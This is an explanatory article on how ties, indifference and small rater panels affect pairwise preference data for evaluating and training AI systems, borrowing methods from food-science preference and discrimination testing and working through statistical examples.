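# Ties, indifference and small rater panels in pairwise preference data for AI

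## What pairwise preference data are and how ties arise

Pairwise preference data are records of comparisons between two answers from AI systems. Someone writes a prompt, one or two systems produce two answers to it, and a rater says which answer is better. The rater may be a paid worker, an expert, a member of the public or another AI system, called an AI judge. Each record holds at least the prompt, the two answers and the verdict.

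Researchers ask for comparisons partly because people find them easier than scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. In some of these tasks, people found it easier to pick the better clip than to score each one, and the picks were just as useful for learning what people wanted. Comparisons can also pick up smaller differences. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, a review of the statistics, notes that a person may distinguish two items when comparing them side by side, even if they would put both in the same like-or-dislike category. However, a comparison has no zero point, so two raters can give identical verdicts on every pair even if one likes everything and the other dislikes everything.

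The number of raters per pair varies. On Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes, so each pair of answers normally gets one vote. Other collectors pay several people to judge the same pair. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses two such data sets: MultiPref, with four raters for each of about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, with three to five raters for each of about 12,000.

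The verdicts are used to evaluate AI systems and to train them. Arena, for example, turns its votes into a public ranking of models. For training, developers fit a reward model, which scores an output given its prompt, and then adjust the AI system so that its outputs score highly. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the "chosen" answer in a training pair is only better than the answer it was compared with, so both may be right or both wrong.

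### From verdicts to scores

Getting from verdicts to scores takes some assumption about how raters choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each output a strength s and sets

P(A beats B) = exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

The log-odds that A beats B equal the difference in their strengths, s_A − s_B. If A has strength 2.1 and B has strength 1.0, the difference is 1.1, and A wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1.1)) = 0.75. Strengths of 102.1 and 101.0 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference.

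A reward model's score plays the part of s. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, the difference between two scores is the log-odds that a rater will prefer one response to the other. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded verdicts most probable, which means minimising, on average over all pairs,

loss = −log σ(s_chosen − s_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

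With the strengths above, the loss is 0.29 if the rater chose A and 1.39 if the rater chose B. A less likely verdict produces a larger loss, so it changes the scores more.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) keeps the same formula and loss but replaces the score with one computed from the language model itself. This score is the log of the ratio between the probability the model now gives an output and the probability the starting model gave it, times a constant. Training on pairs then changes the language model directly.

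This model gives a tie zero probability, because the probabilities that A wins and that B wins always add up to 1. If A and B are equally strong, it predicts that raters will pick each one half the time and never decline to pick. Cattelan traces this to the start of the field, when the traditional models assumed only two possible outcomes. The loss can't represent a tie either, since it needs one "chosen" output and one "rejected" output. It is 0.69 when the scores are equal and falls as the chosen output's score increases relative to the other's, so equal scores never minimize the loss on a single pair. Anyone with ties in the data has to drop them, convert them into wins, or use a model that gives ties their own probability.

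Making raters choose only hides ties. *BayesJudge* (2026) proves that the share of raters with no preference cannot be determined from forced-choice answers. Suppose 60% of forced choices go to A. This could mean that 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B, or that 35% prefer A, 15% prefer B, and the other half have no preference and split evenly when made to pick. No amount of forced-choice data can distinguish these cases, because A is expected to receive 60% of the choices in both.

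### What a tie can mean

Ties are common where raters can record them. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that roughly 30 to 40% of the votes in each of three Arena datasets were ties. A rater may record a tie for at least five reasons: the outputs are equally good, they differ by too little to notice, their merits are hard to weigh against each other, both are bad, or the rater was not paying attention.

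A tie is usually taken to mean that the two responses are equally good. If one system answers "What is the capital of Australia?" with "Canberra" and the other with "Canberra is the capital of Australia", a tie is the correct verdict. Tang and colleagues found signs that many Arena draws happen for this reason. They had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity, and draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings had little effect. A draw on an easy question therefore mostly reflects the question, since models of very different ability can both answer it correctly. Ties in expert comparisons can also reflect similarity more than indecision. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), a study of mathematical proofs written by AI, two experts independently recorded ties on aspects where the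 proofs were similar.

Raters may report a tie because two outputs are equally good or because the difference is too small to notice, and both kinds of tie look the same in the record. For example, two outputs for a one-line thank-you to a landlord might read "Thank you for fixing the boiler so quickly" and "Thank you for fixing the boiler so promptly". One may be slightly better, but few raters will see it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the classic example of 1,000 cups of coffee in a row, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker may call each neighbouring pair equally good but still clearly prefer the first cup to the last. Unlike ties between equally good outputs, a series of these ties doesn't show that the first and last items are equally good. If a developer tests each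 version of a system against the previous one and every test ends in ties, version 10 may still be visibly worse than version 1.

Then there are outputs whose merits are hard to put on one scale. A user writes, "My father has Parkinson's disease. What should I know?" One answer is four kind sentences with two questions to ask the neurologist. The other is a thorough page on symptoms, drugs and prognosis. A rater may be unable to prefer either without thinking them equal, and there is a way to tell the difference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out using the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Improve one option a little. Add the number of a good helpline to the kind answer, say, so that the rater agrees it is now better than it was. If the two answers had been exactly equal, the improved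 one should now win. If the rater still cannot choose, they were not equal. (The improvement has to be easy to notice, or the test will confuse this case with the boiler letters.)

Philosophers disagree about what that test establishes. Some hold that either one answer is better or the two are equal, but that our words are too vague to settle which. Ruth Chang argues for a fourth relation, "on a par", alongside better, worse and equal. People collecting data can use the test without resolving this dispute. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues built a related distinction into their interface by letting people mark two clips as equally good or say that they couldn't compare them. The researchers counted the first kind of answer as half a vote for each clip and discarded the second.

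Voters may also decline to pick a winner because both outputs are bad. Asked "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?", for example, one system answers "Jane Austen" and the other "Charlotte Brontë". Arena gives voters a "both are bad" button for such cases, separate from the ordinary tie. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) assumed that voters press this button when even the better answer falls below the standard they will accept. The vote therefore depends on the voter's standards, which can change, as well as on the answers. In fourteen pairs of unchanged models that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Across all the pairs of unchanged models they studied, the extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner, while the share of ordinary ties stayed the same. That suggests many of these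 voters could have named a winner but chose not to. Pooling "both are bad" votes with ordinary ties therefore mixes voters who see no difference with voters who see one but don't want to reward the better answer.

Inattention can produce a tie on any pair of outputs, though it is more likely when they are long or technical. Suppose two systems answer "Write a function that returns the median of a list", and one function gives wrong results for lists of even length. A tired rater who skims both may see similar code and record a tie. The same rater might as easily click A, so inattention adds false wins as well as false ties. Christiano and colleagues allowed for it by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. As a rough indication of scale, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, discarded 151 of 972 judgments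 for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. When ten of the participants judged the same pairs again three days later, they preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, and the inconsistency may not be due to carelessness. Judgments of "slightly better" were the less consistent ones, as one would expect from people who were nearly indifferent the first time.

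### One rater's tie and a divided panel

A panel can also tie when none of its raters recorded a tie. Suppose four raters judge a pair, and two say A is much better while two say B is much better. The average is zero, as it would be if all four had said "tie". But raters who all said "tie" don't mind which answer they get, whereas with the split panel either choice disappoints half of the raters.

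Zhang and colleagues found such splits, with raters strongly preferring opposite answers, in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Most disagreements, strong or mild, had little to do with mistakes. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% of the MultiPref disagreements the researchers classified and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, while length played a part in 38% and 44%. One MultiPref prompt is a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is 356 words long and the other is 53, and some people prefer the longer one. A split like this may reflect distinct groups of raters with stable tastes, which requires a different kind of model from one built for ties.

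People can be evenly divided without many of them being indifferent, as an older data set used by Cattelan shows. Researchers asked 303 students in Vienna where they would rather spend a semester abroad, two universities at a time, and allowed "no preference" as an answer. The students split almost evenly between Milan and St. Gallen, 135 to 140, and only 28 had no preference. They split less evenly between Milan and Barcelona, 104 to 132, yet 67 had no preference, more than twice as many.

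### Why food science is relevant

Food scientists have worked on the same problem for decades. When a company slightly changes a recipe and asks people to taste the old and new versions, it has to decide what a "no preference" answer means. Tasters are not always offered that answer. *Trends and Directions of Preference Elicitation and Assessment in Food Science* describes the pairwise test as a forced choice between two products. A person can prefer one of two samples and dislike both, so *Consumer Perceptions and Acceptability of Traditional Dishes Prepared with Provitamin A-Biofortified Maize* also had tasters rate each dish on a five-point scale of faces.

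The field's most useful finding for AI is that many tasters report a preference between two identical samples even when they may answer "no preference", so indifference can be recorded as a win. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, by Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, treats it as well established that a sizable proportion of people do this. In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs*, a majority did. The researchers attributed this to hidden demands of the test: people who have agreed to compare things feel that they ought to find a difference.

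### An example to work with

Suppose a team compares two AI systems, A and B, and collects 200 judgments. Raters prefer A in 70, prefer B in 50 and record a tie in 80. These figures are invented, and later calculations reuse them.

A has more wins, but it is not obvious what the team should conclude from the three totals alone. The 80 ties might come from easy prompts that both systems answered perfectly, or from hard ones that both got wrong. Some of the 120 decisive judgments might come from raters who had no preference but felt obliged to name a winner. It also matters whether 200 people gave one judgment each or five people gave forty, and whether the 50 votes for B are scattered at random or come from a group that consistently wants something A does not offer. A's share of the votes depends on how the team counts the ties. Some of these uncertainties depend on which answers the team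 let raters give.

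## Choosing the answers raters may give

The simplest format is forced choice, in which the rater sees two outputs and must pick one. The results are easy to test because, if raters have no preference overall, their votes should look like coin tosses. *Paired Preference*, a protocol from the Australian Wine Research Institute (AWRI), requires tasters to choose one of two wines. Even seven tasters are enough to show that people prefer one wine to the other if all seven choose the same one, which would happen by chance only once in 64 tries.

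Forced choice also gives every pair a winner and a loser, which the Bradley-Terry model and DPO require. But the team can't learn how many raters had no preference, or distinguish a rater who strongly preferred A from one who barely preferred it.

*Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test* (2012), from ASTM, a standards body whose methods food companies use, advises having indifferent raters pick at random. They can then write in the comments that they had no preference. If they follow the instruction, about half of them will choose each answer. But few raters will toss a real coin. Some may always click the answer on the left, and a team can cancel out that habit by showing each output on the left half the time. Others may choose the longer answer, which swapping positions doesn't correct. A team that forces choices on near-identical pairs could therefore teach its system to write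 longer answers even though raters didn't prefer them.

### Offering "no preference"

A no-preference option records ties and allows more analyses. The team can compute net preference, fit a model that gives ties their own probability, or exclude the ties and analyse only the decisive judgments. However, the option may miss the weak preferences of raters who would have picked a winner if forced to choose.

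Two current ASTM standards allow both forced-choice tests and tests with a no-preference option: the *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test* (2025) and the *Standard Guide for Acceptance and Preference Testing with Consumers* (2026). The guide used to cover only two-sample tests but now also covers larger sets of products.

Castura (2018), in *Historical Developments in the ASTM Guide for Sensory Claim Substantiation*, describes how ASTM moved towards offering a "no preference" option in tests that support advertising claims. Under ASTM's *Standard Guide for Sensory Claim Substantiation* (1998), an interviewer asked a forced-choice question but accepted "no preference" from anyone who volunteered it. By 2016, ASTM wanted the option on the ballot. The older procedure is likely to have produced fewer ties, because an obliging taster is probably more willing to tick a box than to tell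 an interviewer that neither answer fits.

The main argument against a tie option is that raters can use it to avoid difficult comparisons. A rater who would have found a difference after another minute can stop reading and record a tie. Raters with a slight preference may also record a tie, though slight preferences could be informative when combined over thousands of judgments.

On the other hand, a forced answer from someone with no preference is noise, and it can change the result considerably. *Measuring Simple Preferences* (1985), a working paper on product testing, attributes the choices of people who can't tell two products apart to chance and warns that these choices bias the result. Suppose 60% of tasters can't tell two colas apart and the other 40% all prefer A. Forced choice would show A winning by about 70 to 30, even though nobody preferred B.

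Market researchers Baumgardner and Tatham point out that people in preference tests do say "don't know" or "no preference", even if textbooks assume otherwise. They think the analysis should therefore include this third outcome.

Offering a "no preference" option doesn't ensure that indifferent people will use it, since many tasters state a preference even between identical samples. The wording of the test can greatly change how many do so. Researchers sometimes use identical samples to select tasters who respond only to the product, which usually leaves about 20 to 35% of the original group. In *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics*, unusual instructions and questions raised this to 80 to 90%. An AI team that adds a "no preference" button should therefore tell raters that some pairs may have no better answer and that a tie is a good response.

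*Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing* compared three test designs using the same people and products. The 100 consumers tasted two fruit drinks, sweetened with 7% and 8% sugar, and two kinds of potato chips, one with less salt. The designs presented samples in pairs, in threes, or in fours made up of two identical pairs. In each design, fewer than 30% of people chose "no preference", and the sweeter drink and the saltier chips came out slightly ahead. But the lead was statistically significant for the drinks only with pairs, and for the chips only with three samples. A company running just one of these tests could therefore have reached a different conclusion depending on which one it picked.

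The result for the chips needs some caution. *Confirmation of odd sample bias in triadic design preference test* tested 256 consumers with orange juices that were hard to tell apart and confirmed that a three-sample design biases answers about the odd one out.

The experiment with drinks and chips also showed that people sometimes chose "no preference" whether or not they could tell the products apart. A team therefore can't infer from a tie alone whether raters noticed a difference. ASTM now states that a significant preference implies that people perceive the products as different. The reverse doesn't hold, because people may notice a difference and not care about it.

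### How ties would divide under forced choice

Researchers who collect ties often remove them before the analysis. Baumgardner and Tatham compare splitting the ties evenly, splitting them in proportion to the other votes, and dropping them. Both kinds of splitting require guessing how undecided raters would have voted.

The choice of which answers to allow can decide the result. For example, 67 of the 303 Vienna students had no preference between Barcelona and Milan. The last column below gives the approximate probability of a gap at least this large if the two cities were equally popular.

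| Treatment of the 67 ties | Barcelona | Milan | Probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Split evenly | 165.5 | 137.5 | 11% |
| Split in proportion | 169.5 | 133.5 | 4% |
| Dropped | 132 | 104 | 7% |
| Kept as a third outcome | 132 | 104 | 7% |

Only the proportional split gives a p-value below the usual 5% threshold. It gives Barcelona the same 56% share as dropping the ties does, but it counts 303 people as having a preference when only 236 did. The 67 added votes make the result look more certain than it is. Baumgardner and Tatham call this treatment "especially dangerous" because it can easily show a difference where none exists. They also dislike the even split, which makes real differences harder to detect and assigns people answers they never gave.

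They recommend keeping all three outcomes. With P_A and P_B as the shares of all n people who prefer each item, the test statistic is

z = (P_A − P_B) / √((P_A + P_B) / (n − 1))

For the students, z is 1.82, just below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. Dropping the ties gives almost the same value. ASTM says that researchers should report the percentage of "no preference" answers however they treat them, and take it into account when deciding what to do.

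None of these treatments tests how undecided people would divide if they had to choose. ASTM's instruction to pick at random should produce an even split, but only if people follow it. They may not, because some of those who chose "no preference" in the experiment with drinks and chips could taste the difference, and could have used it to choose if pressed.

A team can measure the division on its own data. It assigns raters at random to two groups and shows both groups the same pairs, but only one group gets a no-preference option. Let a be the share choosing A and n the share recording a tie in the group with the option, and let f be the share choosing A in the forced-choice group. If people who would choose A with the option available would also choose it without the option, then

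share of would-be ties that go to A = (f − a) / n

Suppose that in the group allowed to record ties, 35% choose A, 15% choose B and 50% record a tie. If A gets 60% in the forced-choice group, the votes that would have been ties split evenly, because (60 − 35) / 50 is one half. If A gets 70%, they split 70 to 30, the same ratio as the other votes. If A gets 55%, only 40% of them went to A, so the undecided raters leaned towards B even though most raters with a preference chose A.

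With 500 raters in each group, each judging one pair, the estimate would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish an even split from a 70 to 30 split, but not to detect a slight leaning. The margin grows as ties become rarer. The split may also vary with the kind of pair. Raters have almost no basis for choosing between two thank-you notes that differ by a single word, but when one answer is short and kind and the other is long and thorough, most raters who would have called a tie could pick the same one.

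### Separate buttons for ties and bad pairs

Raters on Arena can choose "both are bad" to report failures that a plain tie would hide. A developer can then use these votes to look for prompts on which every system does poorly.

The "both are bad" button records acceptance, while the others record preference. ASTM distinguishes the two, since someone may choose one product over another and like both of them, or neither. A voter who finds both answers bad, but B less bad, must choose which judgment to report. Many Arena voters seem to face this choice, since the additional "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner. Each such vote may leave the ranking with one fewer usable comparison. An ordinary tie can mean that both answers were excellent or that both were barely adequate.

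Teams can avoid this by asking both which answer is better, if either, and whether the better one is good enough to use. A voter can then report that B is better but still not good enough. Asking both takes more time, and the response to the first question may influence the response to the second. To avoid that influence, ASTM advises against asking more than the preference question about the same samples, and suggests separate tests for anything else. Few AI teams will want to pay for a second test. If they ask both questions together, the preference question should come first, because ASTM has the most confidence in the first response a person gives.

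Christiano and colleagues gave people a separate answer for clips they couldn't compare. Separating this answer from "equally good" also helps the analysis, since only a vote for "equally good" is evidence that two items have similar strengths.

### Graded scales

On a graded scale, raters also say how much better the winner is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives typical labels: "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better". Meta used these four in its work on Llama 2, a language model released in 2023. None of them is a tie, because even a rater who chooses "negligibly better" has to pick a winner.

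Other scales have a zero in the middle, which Afsharrad and colleagues define as the answer for raters who find the two responses about equal or are unsure which is better. This puts confident ties and uncertainty back in the same category, so a team that needs to distinguish them must offer a separate "can't say" answer.

Grades record how strongly raters prefer an answer. On some pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, raters strongly preferred opposite answers, which would look like ordinary disagreement in forced-choice data. The team can also convert grades into wins, ties and losses later, but it should decide whether "negligibly better" counts as a win or a tie before seeing which choice helps its favourite system.

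However, a scale only puts the labels in order. It doesn't show whether the step from "slightly better" to "better" is as large as the step from "better" to "significantly better", and two raters may use the same label differently. Developers have often chosen the distances themselves. Afsharrad and colleagues report that the Llama 2 team tried values of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for its four labels, while the HelpSteer2 team weighted its levels 3, 2 and 1. The alternative is to estimate from the data how large a difference in quality moves raters from one label to the next.

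When Afsharrad and colleagues did this, their models came within one level of the rater's answer about 85% of the time on new data. So a model can learn something from the grades, although the test is lenient, since it accepts "slightly better" when the rater said "better". The lower grades are also less reliable, as the repeat judgments in the study of chatbot memory showed.

Another approach is to score each item separately and compare the scores. In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008) used potato chips, orange juices and chocolate chip cookies to compare a preference question with a no-preference option, a nine-point scale of liking, and a six-point scale that combined liking with willingness to buy. Both scales produced slightly fewer preferences between identical samples than the preference question did, and the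 six-point scale produced the fewest.

The researchers attributed the six-point scale's advantage to its having fewer categories. Two scores chosen at random would match 11% of the time on a nine-point scale and 17% of the time on a six-point scale. A coarser scale therefore creates more ties even if people perceive the same things, and it will also turn some small but real preferences into ties. So a team can't conclude that one pair of systems is more alike than another by comparing tie rates from data sets with different scales.

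### Choosing a format by purpose

The format should depend on what the team will do with the answers. If a company wants to know whether users will mind a cheaper replacement for its model, it should offer a no-preference option. A high share of ties would suggest that they won't mind, and forced choice would hide those ties. The option also suits a choice between two candidates for release, because a narrow win is a weaker reason to switch when only a few raters have a preference.

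For training data, a graded scale with a zero is safer than forced choice, because a developer can leave out the ties later if the method needs a winner but can't find out afterwards which forced choices were guesses. To track how often systems fail, a team should ask of every pair, including those with a clear winner, whether the better answer is good enough. Forced choice fits best when raters can easily tell the outputs apart and the team only needs to know which one more people would pick.

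For most other comparisons, a main question with short follow-ups will do:

1. Ask which answer is better, and offer A, B and "no preference". Show each system's output on the left half the time.
2. If the rater records a tie, ask which answer they would pick if they had to, and let them say that they don't lean either way.
3. Then ask why they tied. The choices can be the five causes described earlier, from equally good answers to inattention.

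These follow-ups would give the team with 80 ties out of 200 a better idea of why the ties occurred. The first answer should still stand as the result, since turning every lean into a win would bring back forced choice. The team can report the leans separately as evidence of how the ties would have divided, but they may understate the true leaning, because someone who has just said "no preference" may want to stay consistent.

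If a tie brings two more questions and a win brings none, raters who work quickly will soon notice, and some will name winners to save time. To prevent this, the team can also ask two questions after a win, such as how much better the chosen answer was and why. It could also ask the follow-up questions for a random fifth of all judgments. A small trial will show whether people understand the choices, and ASTM suggests using 10 to 20 people. If several of them pick "equally good" for two answers that are both wrong, the team needs to reword the question before it pays for the other thousand judgments.

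## Checking that raters can tell the outputs apart

A rater who records a tie may or may not have noticed a difference between the two outputs. To find out, a team can run a discrimination test, in which raters try to tell two items apart regardless of which one they like. Food companies use these tests to check whether customers will notice a change of supplier or a cut in a recipe's salt. An AI team could do the same before replacing a model with a cheaper one.

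### Four discrimination tests

Linander (2018), in *Analyzing Product and Individual Differences in Sensory Discrimination Testing*, explains the main designs. In a triangle test, the rater gets three samples in random order, two from one product and one from the other, and has to pick the odd one out. A rater who can't tell the products apart still has a one in three chance of being right.

In a duo-trio test, the rater first tries a reference sample and then two more, one of which comes from the same product as the reference. The rater says which one matches. Guessing gives the right answer half the time.

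Two-alternative forced choice (2-AFC) also has a guessing rate of one half. The tester names a property, such as sweetness, and the rater says which of two samples has more of it. The tester must therefore know beforehand how the products differ, which the triangle and duo-trio tests don't require.

In a same-different test, the rater gets two samples and says whether they are the same. This test has no meaningful guessing rate, because the answer depends on how big a difference the rater needs before saying "different". The tester therefore needs both identical and different pairs to interpret the result. Suppose raters answer "different" for 60% of the pairs that differ. They can barely tell the samples apart if they also give that answer for 55% of identical pairs, but they can tell them apart quite well if they give it for only 10%.

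For the triangle, duo-trio and 2-AFC tests, the tester counts the right answers and calculates how often guessing alone would produce at least that many. In *Effects of Hot-Water Extract from Vine Tea (Ampelopsis grossedentata) on Acrylamide Formation*, thirty untrained tasters did triangle tests on bread made with and without the extract. If all thirty guess, the number of right answers X has a binomial distribution with an average of 10, and

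P(X ≥ 15) = Σ C(30, k) (1/3)^k (2/3)^(30−k), summed from k = 15 to 30, = 0.043

Fourteen right answers would give a p-value of 0.090, so the panel needs 15 for significance at the 5% level and 17 at the 1% level. The bread researchers used these two cut-offs.

If 15 of the 30 are right, it doesn't follow that 15 people can tell the breads apart, since some of them guessed. Suppose a share D of the panel can always tell and everyone else guesses, with guessing rate g. Then

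share correct = g + D(1 − g)

If half the answers in a triangle test are correct, the estimated share of people who noticed the difference, D, is (1/2 − 1/3) / (2/3), or one quarter. That amounts to only seven or eight people.

### d-prime

The problem with D is that it depends on the test. Linander describes Gridgeman's paradox, a puzzle from 1970 in which people seemed able to tell products apart in a 2-AFC test but not in a triangle test of the same products.

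The same product doesn't leave exactly the same impression each time. Suppose two cups of one tea leave sweetness impressions of 4 and 6, and a cup of a slightly sweeter tea leaves one of 7. A taster looking for the sweetest cup correctly picks the third, but the same taster looking for the odd one out wrongly picks the first, because 6 and 7 are closer together. *Fast likelihood evaluation for multivariate sensory discrimination models* (Greengard, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for the triangle test, where the rater picks the item whose impression is farthest from the other two.

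The usual model assumes that impressions of each product follow a normal distribution, with means μ_A and μ_B and the same standard deviation σ. The difference between the products is then

d-prime = (μ_B − μ_A) / σ

In a 2-AFC test the rater is right whenever the stronger product leaves the stronger impression. The difference between two impressions has a standard deviation of √2 σ, so

P(correct) = Φ(d-prime / √2)

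where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The duo-trio test has a longer formula, P(correct) = 1 − Φ(d/√2) − Φ(d/√6) + 2Φ(d/√2)Φ(d/√6), with d standing for d-prime, and the triangle test needs an integral. The table gives the results when d-prime is 1, so that the products differ by one standard deviation of perceptual noise.

| Test | Correct by guessing | Correct when d-prime is 1 | Apparent share who can tell (D) |
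|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2-AFC | 50% | 76% | 52% |
| Duo-trio | 50% | 58% | 16% |
| Triangle | 33% | 42% | 13% |

The estimated share of the panel that can tell the same two products apart is half in one test and an eighth in another. Because this estimate depends on the test, researchers prefer to report d-prime. If 15 of the thirty bread tasters answered correctly, d-prime would be about 1.5.

In practice, d-prime may not be entirely independent of the test either. In *Does the τ estimate from same-different test data...*, Castura, King and Findlay (2019) compared the same-different test with the tetrad test, in which people sort four samples into two matching pairs. The same-different test gave larger estimates of d-prime, and they questioned whether the two tests measure on the same scale. A team that wants to compare d-prime across several pairs of systems should use the same test for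 all of them.

### Why preference and discrimination tests can disagree

People who can tell two things apart may still have no preference between them, or may disagree about which is better. In *Large sensory analysis of vegetables from conventional, organic and no-till practices*, Loustau, Lefer and Ducos (2022) ran triangle tests with 15 panels and 942 untrained consumers in south-west France, then asked each person whether they preferred the odd sample or the other two. Ten panels could tell the vegetables apart at the 5% level, but only four showed a significant preference. Of those four, one preferred the taste of no-till vegetables to organic and another preferred organic to no-till.

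Their courgettes are a clear case. Of 43 people comparing organic with conventional ones, 23 found the odd sample, where guessing would yield about 14 (p = 0.005). The researchers estimated that 13 people had really noticed the difference. Of these, about six preferred the organic courgettes and seven the conventional ones. A team that had asked only for preferences would have seen an even split and might have concluded that the two kinds taste the same. (Asking for a preference about the odd sample can bias the answer, as other researchers found with orange juice, so the even split is less secure than the discrimination result.)

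The opposite can also happen, with a panel showing a significant preference but failing a triangle test. Suppose d-prime for sweetness is 1 and everyone likes the sweeter drink. Choosing the preferred drink is then the same task as a 2-AFC test, and a panel of 30 should give about 23 votes to the sweeter one, a highly significant result. In a triangle test, the same 30 people should get only 12 or 13 right, short of the 15 they need for significance. So a failed triangle test doesn't invalidate a significant preference.

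The two tests also need different calculations. A 2-AFC test has a correct answer, so only a high count of correct answers matters. A preference has no correct answer, so a lead for either product counts, and *Trends and Directions of Preference Elicitation and Assessment in Food Science* explains that the test is therefore two-sided. When 20 of 30 people pick the sweeter sample, p is 0.049 if they were asked which is sweeter and 0.099 if they were asked which they prefer.

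ASTM's preference standard doesn't cover whether people perceive two samples as different, and refers readers to another standard for that. *Assessing the Bias of Preference, Detection, and Identification Measures of Discrimination Ability* (Buchanan and Henderson, 1992) compared asking people which product they prefer, which one is a named brand, and whether the two are the same. Each question has its own biases, which may change how well people seem to tell products apart.

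### Placebo pairs

A placebo pair is two identical items that the rater believes may differ. It shows how raters answer when there is nothing to prefer. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, most people stated a preference between the items in a placebo pair. Each person also judged a pair of different products, and the order of the two pairs mattered only occasionally and slightly.

The largest experiment, reported in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2003), included more than 2,000 consumers. In the main part, people compared identical potato chips and wrote down their answers. About 30% chose "no preference", and the other 70% or so reported preferring one of the chips. Placing the "no preference" option first, second or third on the sheet made no significant difference. Korean consumers chose "no preference" less often than Americans did.

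The people who gave these answers may have made up a preference, or they may really have had one. Two bites of the same chip can leave different impressions, and a person who found the second bite saltier is reporting an honest preference, even though the difference is noise. A placebo pair can't distinguish honest preferences like this from politeness or guessing. It does show that a stated preference, on its own, is weak evidence of a difference between the products.

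Kim and colleagues raised the main objection, that the test situation encourages people to state a preference, and the evidence supports it. When Jeon and colleagues offered two or three kinds of "no preference" answer instead of one, up to about 60% of people chose them, twice the usual share. The reversed instructions in *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics* had an even larger effect. The share of people who state a preference between identical samples therefore depends on the test as much as on the people. This makes placebo pairs more useful, because they show how strongly a particular test encourages preferences, but it also means that nobody can apply a published share to a test with different wording.

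*Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, a comparison of drinks and chips by the sensory software company Compusense, included an identical pair. Fewer than 30% of people chose "no preference" in any of the designs. In the final results, from 90 people, even those who answered consistently when they met the same products twice within one test contradicted themselves in another. The researchers concluded that when differences are this small, only the totals are informative. One rater's vote between two similar AI outputs is probably no more reliable than these individual answers.

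### Removing raters who fail

A team can also use a placebo pair to screen raters, by showing everyone two identical outputs and dropping anyone who states a preference. *Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes this as a way to find people who avoid the "no preference" option, but reports that it leaves a much smaller sample. Usually 20 to 35% of raters pass, so a panel of 200 shrinks to between 40 and 70 people.

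Sung and colleagues found that fewer people fail when the answers are about what they would buy rather than what they like, for potato chips, milk and orange juice. An AI team could try asking "Which of these answers would you use?", with "either one" as an option, but someone would need to test whether this works for text.

The raters who pass may also not be the right ones to keep. A rater who picks "no preference" at random on 30% of all pairs will pass a single placebo pair 30% of the time, so a screen that passes 30% of the panel may be selecting people by luck. A rater who records a tie every time, without reading, always passes. Some of those who fail would have stated a sound preference between two products that do differ. After screening, the panel leans towards people who like to answer "no preference", which raises the tie rate on every other pair.

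A fairer screen would use several placebo pairs and a few pairs with an obvious difference, and remove only raters who do badly on both. Without such a screen, it is better to keep every rater and use the placebo answers as a baseline for the whole panel.

### Identicality norms

In 2012 Ennis and Ennis proposed calling that baseline an identicality norm, meaning the split of answers to expect within a product category when the two items are identical. The team then checks whether the answers for the real pair differ from the norm.

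In the running example, raters gave A 70 wins and B 50, with 80 ties. Suppose the norm is 30% for each output and 40% ties. Out of 200 judgments it predicts 60 wins for A, 80 ties and 60 wins for B. The chi-square statistic adds up the squared gaps, each divided by the expected count:

χ² = (70 − 60)²/60 + (80 − 80)²/80 + (50 − 60)²/60 = 3.33

With two degrees of freedom, p is 0.19. The raters' answers are about what the team could expect if the outputs were identical.

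This calculation treats the norm as exactly known, but a norm estimated from placebo pairs has its own sampling error. Christensen and colleagues showed that, as a result, the test proposed by Ennis and Ennis produces too many false positives unless the norm comes from a very large sample. If the team collected only 100 placebo judgments, and these split 30, 40 and 30, it should compare the real counts with the placebo counts. Pooling them gives 100 wins for A, 120 ties and 80 wins for B out of 300, so the expected counts are 66.7, 80 and 53.3 for the real pair and 33.3, 40 and 26.7 for the placebo pair. Chi-square falls to 1.13 and p rises to 0.57.

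With n real judgments and m placebo judgments, ignoring the error in the norm inflates chi-square by a factor of about 1 + n/m, which is three here. A test that should give false positives 5% of the time would then give them about 37% of the time. With 2,000 placebo judgments, the rate would be about 7%, which most teams could accept.

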